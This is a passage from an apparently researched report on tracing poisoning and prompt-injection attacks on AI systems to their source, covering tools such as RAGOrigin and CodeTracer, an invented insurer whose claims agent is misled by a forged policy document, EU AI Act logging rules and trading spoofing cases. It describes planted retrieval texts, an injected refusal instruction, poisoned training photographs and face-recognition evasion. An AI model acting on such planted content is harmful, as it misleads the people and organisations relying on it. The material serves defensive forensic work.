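Examining texts beyond the ones the agent read can find planted texts that ranked slightly too low for the agent to read this time but would cause the same error later. It also gives the algorithm harmless texts for comparison. When the researchers restricted the tool to the top five texts, it missed 80 per cent of the planted ones under one attack, probably because all five were often planted and the algorithm still split them into two groups.

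### How well RAGOrigin did

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on seven datasets with fifteen attacks. Five datasets were standard question-answering collections with 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. The sixth had open-ended questions, and the seventh, the largest, combined three collections for a total of 16.7 million texts. In the main tests, they planted five texts for each question and collected 100 wrong answers per attack.

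On the five standard collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of harmless texts and missed fewer than 1 per cent of planted ones. On the 16.7 million texts, it wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of harmless texts and missed at most 1 per cent of planted ones. After the researchers removed the texts it had flagged, the main attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Attacks designed to fool the scoring made little difference.

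These rates apply only to the small set of texts that the tool examined. The published results imply that attackers planted between about a fifth and a half of those texts. In the insurer's case, 18 of the 20 passages are harmless, so with a 3 per cent false positive rate the tool would flag about one harmless passage in every two investigations. A person should therefore read each flagged passage before anyone deletes it.

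A harder problem is that K-means always produces two groups, so the tool will flag one as poisoned even when nobody has planted anything. The researchers suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check identified 97 per cent of the errors they collected that were not caused by poisoning. It would help the insurer less, because a language model without documents has no information about the insurer's ceilings. The tool could also flag a genuine but outdated policy document, since it would rank high and lead to the wrong answer just as a forgery does.

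The tool also searches the collection as it is now. In the researchers' tests, adding ten relevant texts per question after the error had little effect, but the tool cannot find a planted text that the attacker has since removed. The insurer should therefore use the version history to rebuild the library as it was on the day of the payment, and run the tool on that copy.

### When a text's link to the answer is disguised

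RAGForensics did nearly as well as RAGOrigin against attacks that plant a specific false answer, but much worse against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Against one of these, Phantom, it missed 79 per cent of the planted texts in one collection and 87 per cent in another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's reliance on a language model's judgment of meaning. In their example, a planted text repeats a question about elephants and instructs the system to reply only that it cannot provide false or misleading information. The judging model classified the text as a restatement of the question and the reply as a standard disclaimer, so it labelled the text harmless. RAGOrigin instead measures how much more likely a language model is to produce the reply after reading the text, and this number was high even though the wording looked innocent.

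The simpler tool might be enough to trace a forged payment ceiling, but the insurer would need RAGOrigin if somebody planted texts that made the agent decline valid claims. Both tools depend on honest complaints. A competitor could falsely report a correct answer as wrong to get a genuine document removed, which is another reason for a person to check the result. RAGOrigin's tests covered single questions and answers, not an agent working through several steps.

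### From one payment to 1,120

In the insurer's invented case, an auditor questions the payment on claim 48213 on 1 December. The investigator first works back to the upload:

| Record | What it shows | What remains to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Library as it stood on 17 November | 40,000 passages | 40,000 passages |
| Retrieval entry and bindings | The agent read and cited section 4 of policy WD-7 | 1 passage |
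| Version history | Version 6 had a ceiling of 1,000 euros, and version 7 has none | 1 change |
| Upload history | staff-052 uploaded version 7 on 3 November, with no approver | 1 account |

The overpayment occurs in 19 of 20 replays with version 7 and in none of 20 with version 6. The investigator then runs RAGOrigin on the rebuilt library and finds the planted page of questions. The agent had not read that page for this claim, but a differently worded search could have retrieved it. The same account had uploaded the page on 4 November. An editor might accidentally drop a ceiling from one document, but the same omission in two is much less likely to be an accident.

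The upload history identifies only the account, staff-052, so the investigator still has to find out who was using it. Someone may have stolen the password. The insurer withdraws both documents, restores version 6 and compares the account's other uploads with the signed originals.

It then has to find everyone else whom the agent overpaid:

| Condition | Record | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Handled between 3 and 30 November | Input log | 560,000 |
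| Agent read either planted document | Document versions in each record | 8,400 |
| Agent made a payment | Tool calls | 7,100 |
| Payment exceeded 1,000 euros | Tool calls | 1,260 |
| Customer had not bought a higher ceiling | Insurance contracts | 1,120 |

The overpayments average 410 euros each and total about 459,000 euros. If the insurer had not recorded document versions, it would have to recheck every water-damage claim from those weeks. When the insurer contacts the customers, it should tell them they did nothing wrong.

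### Recording which data trained which model

The same approach works for the classifier only if the insurer recorded what went into each version. A lineage record, which links a model version to its training data, might look like this:

```
CLASSIFIER      damage-grader, version 2026-Q4
 trained        2026-10-02, training code 8.3, seed 7
 started from   image-base 2, hash 90de
 training set   5,520,000 photographs, Merkle root a71f
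 in use         from 2026-10-05

ONE PHOTOGRAPH IN THE SET
 file           hash d20b, claim 31877, received 2026-07-14
 source         garage-412
 grade          severe damage
 graded by      version 2026-Q3, no human check
```

At 200 bytes per photograph, the list for one quarter takes up about 1.1 GB. The insurer can use it to find every photograph from one garage and every model version trained on them. The list does not show which photographs caused a particular error.

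### Poison Forensics and its limits

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) were the first to trace a neural network's error back to planted training data. They looked for groups of examples, because one poisoned example usually has too little effect to measure. An older technique that estimates each example's influence separately had precision and recall below 69 per cent on a small image dataset, and had not finished running after 15 days on a large one.

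Their method starts from one wrong decision and needs the model, its training data and the training software:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's parameters would change if it unlearned that example.
2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it approximately unlearns one cluster. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster is innocent.
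4. Discard the innocent cluster and split the rest again, until no further cluster can go.

The researchers tested the method against six attacks on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it flagged at least 96.8 per cent of all poisoned examples (recall). A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The method also correctly ruled out poisoning as the cause of the evasion attacks and ordinary errors in their tests.

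Some of these tests were easier than the insurer's problem would be. In the attacks that also falsified labels, the attacker normally controlled 10 per cent of the training data. For the insurer, that would be 552,000 photographs a quarter, far more than a few garages could submit. Shan and colleagues stress that nobody can assign blame without trustworthy records of where the data came from, and that an attacker might stage an error to frame an innocent supplier.

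### Large models since 2022

The method has not carried over well to language models. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted version to code-completion models. The adapted version missed 17 to 89 per cent of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack.

CodeTracer traces a malicious completion to poisoned training files by comparing their content instead of their effects on the model. A language model first summarises what is unsafe about the completion. The tool then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and a language model judges whether each contains the same flaw. In tests with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files. Removing the files it identified and retraining the model cut the attack's success rate to 3 per cent or less.

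In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files. These were only 0.05 per cent of the clean files, but two-thirds of all the files it flagged. An operator can delete 40 clean files from a training set with little loss, but should not accuse their authors of poisoning it. The approach also depends on the bad output resembling the bad training data, which is more likely for code than for photographs of cars. It covers only fine-tuning data, because the researchers assumed that the original model was clean.

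RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and CodeTracer share an author, Minghong Fang. Each outperformed competing methods in tests run by its own developers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Tracing an output to the vast data behind a general-purpose model is harder. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call it "a fundamental open problem". Their method slightly adjusts the model to make a given output both more and less likely, and measures how its errors on each training example change. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) ranks the training examples behind harmful answers, backdoors and false knowledge. Its tests used planted examples, because nobody knows which examples in real training data are responsible for a given output.

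*DebugLM* (2026) argues that such methods take a lot of computation, give only approximate results, and become unstable when developers train a model in several stages. It proposes building the link between outputs and data into the model during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) aims to identify malicious participants when many organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

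An insurer that rents its language model cannot use any of these methods on the provider's training data. It can run a simpler test on its own classifier by training several copies with the suspect garages' photographs, several without them, and several without an equal number of photographs from other garages. If the wrong grade disappears only when the suspect garages' photographs are left out, those photographs probably caused it.

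### When the log becomes training data

The insurer's classifier learns from the photographs it has already graded. If it grades a claimant's doctored photograph as "severe damage" and nobody checks the grade, the next version will learn from that photograph as an example of severe damage. A single successful evasion therefore also poisons the training data, and the attacker doesn't need access to the training system.

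Other systems have the same weakness. If the insurer fine-tuned its agent on logged claims, the 1,120 overpayments would become examples of how to settle water damage claims. If it trained a new injection detector on old letters labeled by the old detector, the new one would learn to pass the attacks the old one missed.

An attacker can supply a small share of the log but a large share of the examples of one kind of damage. Suppose twelve dishonest garages together file 50 claims a week. In 13 weeks they submit 1,950 photographs, or 0.035 per cent of the training set. If all of these show one kind of scuff on one car model, and honest customers submit only 3,000 such photographs, the garages supply 39 per cent of the training photographs of that scuff on that model.

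Several safeguards would limit the damage:

- **Quarantine.** The insurer holds new photographs back from training for three months, so that complaints and inspections can expose some of the bad ones. The classifier then learns about new cars and paints later. A poisoned photograph may also take three months longer to come to light, so the insurer would have to keep its photographs for 15 months instead of 12.
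- **Independent grades.** Photographs that only the classifier has graded stay out of the training set. A repair invoice is not enough confirmation, because a dishonest garage writes its own invoices. The insurer could have its own assessors inspect a random sample of cars.
- **Source limits.** No garage may supply more than 1 per cent of the photographs of any one kind of damage on any one car model. This would cut the twelve garages' share from 39 to at most 12 per cent. An overall limit would not affect them at all. Attackers can get around the limit by recruiting more garages, and large honest garages will lose some of their examples.
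- **A trusted test set.** Before release, each new version grades a fixed set of photographs that the insurer took itself. A sudden change for one kind of damage is a reason to delay the release and look at what was new in the training data.

If poisoned photographs still get through, the insurer needs to be able to remove them and retrain. It can return to the last model version trained before the garages' first photograph arrived, remove the garages' photographs from the training set, and train a replacement. It should then use the replacement to regrade the stored photographs from every claim the poisoned versions handled.

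The lineage record's "started from" entry shows whether a version could have inherited poisoned behaviour from an earlier one. The insurer trains each classifier afresh from the same base model, so training a new version without the photographs removes their effect. If each version started from the previous one, the poisoned behaviour could persist after the photographs were removed, and the insurer would have to retrain every version since the first poisoned one.

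## What the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log

The insurer keeps document versions, full contexts and lists of training photographs because they help it investigate. EU law will soon make logging compulsory for some AI systems, though it requires much less than an investigator would want. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, providers must build "high-risk" systems to record certain events automatically, but nobody is required to keep every input.

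A provider places a system on the market, or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. An organisation that builds a system for itself, as the insurer did with its classifier, is both the provider and the deployer.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, and an AI system that keeps one of those products safe can also be high-risk. The insurer's systems probably don't fall under either annex, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for scratched doors. The insurer's systems are still a useful test of what the rules would achieve.

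### When the duties begin

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed the dates but not the wording of the five articles that matter most for input logs.

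| Article | Duty | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Record events automatically | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 15 | Resist attacks, including poisoning and adversarial examples | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers monitor the system and keep the logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
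| 73 | Providers report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The EU did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73's reporting duty. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply only from the later dates, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

The high-risk rules exempt a system that a provider lawfully put on the market before the relevant date, until its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to new units of the same type and model, so a provider could go on selling a system with poor logs for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether retraining a classifier every three months, as the insurer does, counts as a significant design change.

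The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also narrow the duties for Annex I products before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify where product laws already give equivalent protection. It can then limit how Articles 12, 15 and 19, among others, apply to those products.

### Article 12 covers events, not every input

Under *Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The system has to be able to record events that are relevant to:

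- identifying situations in which it may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification (broadly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose);
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

"Risk" here covers only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a fraud that only costs the insurer money may not count. The fraud could still be relevant to the other two purposes, since it shows that the system is performing badly.

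The Act does not list the events, and providers could read the article in two ways. On a narrow reading, an event is something unusual, such as an error, an alarm or an employee overruling the system. The insurer's forged policy document caused none of these. On a broad reading, fetching a document is a relevant event if a bad document could lead to harm, and the log should show which document the system fetched. No court or authority has had to choose between these readings, because the article does not yet apply.

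### A face altered so as not to match

Article 12 expressly requires a system to record input data in only one case. This is remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces with a database. For these systems, the log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use;
- the database against which the system checked the input;
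- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the people who verified the results.

Suppose a camera at a railway station compares 50,000 faces a day with a list of wanted people and reports 20 matches. The log has to contain the 20 matched faces, but the system may discard the other 49,980. If a wanted man wears glasses with a printed pattern that misleads the system, his face is among those 49,980. If the system discards it and the police later learn from a witness that he was there, they cannot tell from the log whether he deceived the system, the system made an ordinary mistake, or he never faced the camera.

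If someone instead alters their face to match another person on the list, the log keeps the image and records who checked it. The minimum required log therefore preserves evidence of impersonation and false matches, but not of evasion.

This gap matters most for live cameras. The draft European standard discussed below distinguishes comparing a stream of passers-by with a watchlist from checking one known suspect's photograph against a database. In the second case, the police chose the photograph and should still have it in the case file, even if the search found nothing.

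The gap exists for a good reason, because to catch the man with the glasses, the operator would have to keep the faces of nearly 50,000 people a day who are not on any list, and data-protection law may well forbid that. As a compromise, the operator could keep near misses for a few days. If the system reports a match at a similarity of 0.80, these could be the faces that score between 0.70 and 0.80. This might catch a weak disguise, but a strong one would lower the score to that of a stranger. The operator would then have a reason to keep the image only if a detector recognised the pattern itself.

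These special rules do not cover identity checks that only confirm whether people are who they claim to be. ID.me's face checks, which attackers tried to fool 80,000 times in 2020, were of this kind.

### Article 15 requires defences against attacks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

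The article defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data and does not mention retrieval stores, agent memory or prompt injection. The general duty to withstand attacks should cover a forged policy document or a hidden instruction in a letter. It is less clear whether the duty covers a dishonest claims handler, because the handler is neither unauthorised nor a third party in the usual sense.

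Providers of systems that keep learning after deployment must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Something similar happens when the insurer's classifier learns from its own wrong grades.

Article 15 does not specify what to log. Read together with Article 12, it suggests that an alarm from an attack detector is worth logging, at least if the attack could endanger people, but an undetected attack would produce no alarm to log. Providers may also be able to satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as the 2026 amendment confirms that a system can qualify this way.

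### Six months is the minimum

Under *Article 19*, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, providers must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. *Record keeping*, a guide from aai-institute, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs they control. EU or national law can override this minimum, and Article 19 mentions data-protection law in particular. Financial institutions keep these logs under their own sector's rules.

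The insurer keeps full text contexts for only the six-month minimum, but keeps photographs for twice as long because poisoning takes longer to notice. A provider that kept everything for only six months would have deleted the garage's first photographs before anyone had a reason to look at them. The requirement that the period "suits the system's purpose" matters more than the minimum, because it means the provider must consider how long its system's failures can go unnoticed.

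The six-month retention period also applies only to what the system logged. If the system never recorded the letter, both parties can keep the complete log for years and it still won't contain the letter.

### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The garage's nine overpayments would probably not qualify.

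The provider must report the incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. RGPD's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists the shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

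A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Commission interprets "immediately" in its guidance as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must file the report itself, according to the *Serious incident guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

"Reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than proof, and the replays in the garage case would easily meet it. An investigator could run them within a day if the log contained the full context. Otherwise, the provider might have to report that something went wrong without being able to explain why.

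The European Commission's *Article 73* also bars a provider from investigating an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. Without telling them, a provider should still be able to replay inputs on a separate copy, but not edit the live system prompt to see whether the fault goes away.

Some incidents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It generally oversees systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order these providers to keep all the data it considers necessary to check compliance. Like the American court order to OpenAI, such an order could override a company's deletion schedule.

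When a high-risk system is built on another organisation's model, Article 25 requires the system's provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. If the insurer had been bound by this rule, it could have used the agreement to secure dated model versions, notice before a version is withdrawn, and access to old versions for replays.

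### What the two draft standards add

Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion prEN 18229-1, describe how to meet Article 12 in practice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one relates it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

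Neither draft offers that benefit yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In September, the StandICT website still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. The Annex III rules start about six months later, so any further delay would leave providers little time.

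The international draft that CEN published as *Artificial intelligence* (2025) makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. Its triggers for logging fall into three groups:

| Source of the trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Detected adversarial attacks, inputs outside the intended domain, unwanted bias, drift |
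| Human oversight | Interventions by staff |

The draft allows logs to include inputs such as camera images, but does not require logging every input. It says operators can record input streams at different rates, for example more often during a cyberattack.

Denser logging would help against someone who tests hundreds of altered photographs. The detectors described earlier detect such an attack after roughly 20 to 45 queries, and the system could then log every later query in full. It would lose the first few dozen queries unless it also held all recent inputs in a temporary store and copied them to the log upon detection. Denser logging does not help against a single letter with a hidden instruction, because the attack is over before the logging rate increases.

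The draft also requires technical documentation that explains and justifies how the provider decided which events are relevant and which to log. It must also cover what happens when the log runs out of space. According to *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German engineering association, the information to record includes error messages, failed operations and retries, along with times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. These records would capture software faults well, but many attacks on AI systems don't cause any.

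CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability for Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft takes its general definition of traceability from EN 18286, a quality management standard that the British standards body BSI published in July 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*).

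A log can pass this test without revealing an attack. When the insurer's agent paid claim 48213, it was the right version and was doing the job the insurer built it for. A log could prove both points without showing that the agent had read a forged document.

The draft's definition of harm has a similar effect. It covers injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights, but it includes property damage only if that damage can lead to one of these. Threats to the AI system count as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. A provider could therefore decide that it need not log failed attacks, although repeated failures are often the best warning that a later attack will succeed.

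The draft's retention rule is better than a flat six months. If an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. The provider therefore has to estimate how long harm takes to surface, as the insurer did when it arrived at twelve months for photographs. The rule would not have bound the insurer, because a mistaken payment is reversible and usually isn't harm in the draft's sense.

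### Whether a minimal log could trace each attack

Suppose that the insurer's systems were high-risk and that it followed the narrow reading of Article 12. For each decision, it records the time, the user, the system version, the output, and any error, alarm or intervention by staff. It keeps the input only when a detector raises an alarm, and deletes everything after six months. An investigator would get this far with each attack:

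| Attack | Could the investigator trace it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example that raised an alarm | Probably | The original, if the log kept only the shrunken image |
| Adversarial example that raised no alarm | No | The photograph |
| Long series of trial photographs | In part, from the number of requests | Fingerprints or embeddings to show that the photographs were alike |
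| Poisoned training data | No | The list of training photographs and their sources |
| Poisoned retrieval store | No | The document's version and upload history |
| Poisoned agent memory | No | The note and the letter behind it |
| Direct prompt injection | In part, as far as the handler's account | What the handler typed |
| Indirect prompt injection | No, unless a detector flagged the letter | The text the agent read |

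Other parts of the Act fill a few of these gaps. For example, the technical documentation has to describe where training data came from, but the investigator could not learn from a general description which photographs one garage supplied.

The detectors largely determine which inputs such a log keeps, so the insurer would lose the inputs from attacks they miss.

The broad reading of Article 12 would give a much better result, and for agents it is probably more convincing. The article ties the level of traceability to the system's purpose. If an agent acts on letters from strangers, nobody can identify a risky situation without knowing what the letters said. Storing the text also costs little. The case for keeping inputs is weaker for photographs and much weaker for faces in a railway station, where privacy is a serious argument against keeping everything.

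A provider that wants to comply under either reading could start with the risk assessment that the Act also requires. For each attack listed, it can note which record would reveal the cause and how long to keep it. If the assessment lists prompt injection as a risk to people but the system logs none of the text it retrieves, the provider will struggle to justify the omission in its technical documentation.

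## Input records in financial services

Under the AI Act, financial institutions keep the logs of high-risk systems according to their sector's rules. In trading, those rules are much more exact than Article 12. Exchanges record every order, change and cancellation, and US prosecutors have used these records to convict people who deliberately misled other traders' algorithms.

### How spoofing works

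Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Many trading algorithms treat waiting orders as evidence of supply and demand, so a large sell order suggests that the price is about to fall. The US Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used two custom-built programs to do this for about ten weeks in 2011. A jury convicted him in 2015, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). Judge Ripple, who wrote the opinion, describes one round of trading in copper futures, which are contracts to buy or sell copper at a set price on a later date:

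| Order | Price per pound | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Small: sell 5 contracts | $3.2755 | Filled |
| Large: buy | $3.2740, then $3.2745, then $3.2750 | Cancelled |
| Small: buy 5 contracts | $3.2750 | Filled |
| Large: sell 184 contracts in total | $3.2770, then $3.2765 | Cancelled |

The large buy orders made demand look strong, which let Coscia sell five contracts above the market price. The large sell orders then made copper look plentiful, and he bought five contracts back for less. The round took about two-thirds of a second and made him $62.50 before fees on five contracts of 25,000 pounds each. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

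### What the order records proved

The prosecutors had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Cancelling is not suspicious in itself. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders, who use software to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The evidence against him therefore compared his large orders with his small ones, and his trading with everyone else's:

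| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of his large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders | about 52% of his 6,782 small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

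These comparisons required a record of every order, including those that Coscia cancelled within milliseconds. A log of completed trades on the Intercontinental Exchange would have contained about 3,500 of his small orders and 124 of his large ones, but not his other 24,690 large orders. The comparisons also required other traders' orders, which the exchange held. Its compliance director testified that, of the traders they had looked at in that period, only Coscia had completely different cancellation rates for small and large orders.

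The prosecutors also had evidence from outside the order records. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, when one of them began to fill, or when the small orders had filled. The Seventh Circuit noted that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but held that the jury could infer intent from all of it together. An organisation investigating an attack on its AI system will rarely have testimony from the attacker's programmer.

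Identifying the victims was harder because futures trading is anonymous. The prosecution and defense agreed which user identities belonged to Coscia and his traders, and prosecutors collected the orders under those identities. Firms on the other side of the trades then checked their own records. One lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another estimated its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

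Complete records made Coscia's scheme provable, but nobody calculated the total loss. The court accepted that collecting and analysing all the trading logs would have been an insurmountable burden for the prosecution, and used Coscia's gain as an estimate of the loss.

In August 2025, the same court again held that spoofing is fraud, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* describes the case.

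### How far the comparison with attacks on AI goes

Coscia's scheme resembled a fraudster's trial photographs. Each order was valid on its own, but he designed it to provoke a reaction from other people's algorithms, and the pattern appeared only across many records. Spoofers can spread their activity over several people, much as attackers on a classifier switch accounts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) mentions Aleksandr Milrud, a day trader who pleaded guilty in 2015 to recruiting and coordinating overseas traders who placed and cancelled orders. Investigators who grouped orders only by trader could miss such a scheme.

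Spoofing is closer to the forged policy document that misled the insurer's agent than to an adversarial photograph. A spoofed order is false information about supply and demand, and it could mislead a human trader too. An adversarial photograph exploits a weakness in a particular model that a person looking at the same picture may not share.

Spoofers also have to take risks and repeat the scheme. Coscia's large orders at times exposed him to as much as $50 million of unwanted trades, and he needed thousands of rounds to make much money. By contrast, a hidden instruction costs almost nothing to send, and an attacker who sends it in a single letter leaves no pattern of repeated behavior to detect.

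An order is also much easier to record than a letter or a photograph. It has a few fields with fixed meanings, such as price, quantity and side, which together take up well under a kilobyte in a log. One trader's orders are part of what every other trader's algorithm receives, so the exchange's record also serves as a shared input log, though it does not show how a particular algorithm used that information. In Coscia's case, that evidence came from traders, who testified that his orders had tricked their software. A firm whose trading model also learns from news or social media would have to log those inputs itself.

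### What trading firms and exchanges must keep

In the EU, the main rules come from MiFID II, the law on investment services, and from related regulations that have applied since 2018. In the US, stocks and options fall under the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered exchanges to build. Futures, which Coscia traded, have separate audit trails.

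| Who keeps the records | What they keep | Clock accuracy | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-frequency trading firms | Every order, cancellation, trade and quote | Within 100 microseconds of standard time | 5 years |
| EU exchanges and other trading venues | Every order, with codes for the client and for the person or algorithm behind it | Within 100 microseconds for the fastest venues, 1 millisecond for most others | 5 years |
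| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Each step in an order's life, from receipt to trade or cancellation | Within 50 milliseconds for brokers, 100 microseconds for exchanges | At least 5 years |
| US futures exchanges | Every order, change, cancellation and trade | Depends on the exchange | 5 years |

The EU's fastest traders and trading venues must record times to the microsecond (a millionth of a second) or finer, while the US audit trail requires milliseconds, or finer units if a firm's own system uses them.

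An investigator can put events at different firms in order only if the firms' clocks agree closely enough. If two US brokers' clocks are each off by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions, they differ by a tenth of a second. That is about a seventh of one of Coscia's rounds, long enough to make a trade appear to come before the fake order that provoked it. The clocks of two EU high-frequency firms would differ by at most 0.2 milliseconds. The steps of the insurer's agent are usually seconds apart, so ordinary server clocks and step numbers are enough to put them in order.

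In 2025 the European Commission replaced the 2018 clock standard, the source of the EU figures in the table, and extended the duty to synchronise clocks to more kinds of firm. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the CAT. Regulators can still link one person's orders at different brokers using a code derived from the person's Social Security number. The insurer's coded account numbers serve the same purpose.

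US brokers must also protect many of their electronic records against alteration. They can either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that would let an examiner recreate the original version of any changed record.

### Prompts and agents at US brokers

There is no equivalent rule for the inputs of language models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026. FINRA's *GenAI* lists storing prompt and output logs, and tracking which model version a firm used and when, among practices that firms "may want to consider". FINRA does not present them as new obligations. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) calls these suggestions significantly more specific than the previous year's.

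FINRA points out that existing rules apply to AI, including those on supervision, communications and record-keeping. Brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, so if a broker's chatbot answers a customer's question about an investment, the broker probably has to keep the answer. That duty would not clearly cover a document the chatbot retrieved to write the answer.

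FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms say they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. For agents, FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to other systems and clear authority to shut the agent down. It also suggests giving agents no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. The invented insurer's agent can issue payments, so it would not meet that last suggestion.

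An activity log suits agents better than a log of prompts and outputs, but neither term is precise. A firm could reasonably take "prompt" to mean only what an employee typed, and its log would then omit the rest of the context.

### What US bank guidance asks for

Model risk is the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to most credit and fraud models but not to a language-model agent. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

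The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, so it does not require banks to log inputs. It recommends that banks keep an inventory of models, document them, monitor their performance, and compare their outputs with what later happened. A bank has to store outputs to make that comparison, but not inputs. If it kept only the outputs, it might discover that a credit model had begun to approve too many bad loans but be unable to tell whether applicants had learned to deceive the model or the economy had changed.

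At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also announced that it plans to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

Later in 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with the Trump administration's terminology. One of the framework's 16 components is documentation and auditability. The framework bases risk on the possible consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft text. It gives examiners considerations to apply with judgment and is not a logging rule.

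### How applicants shape what a credit model receives

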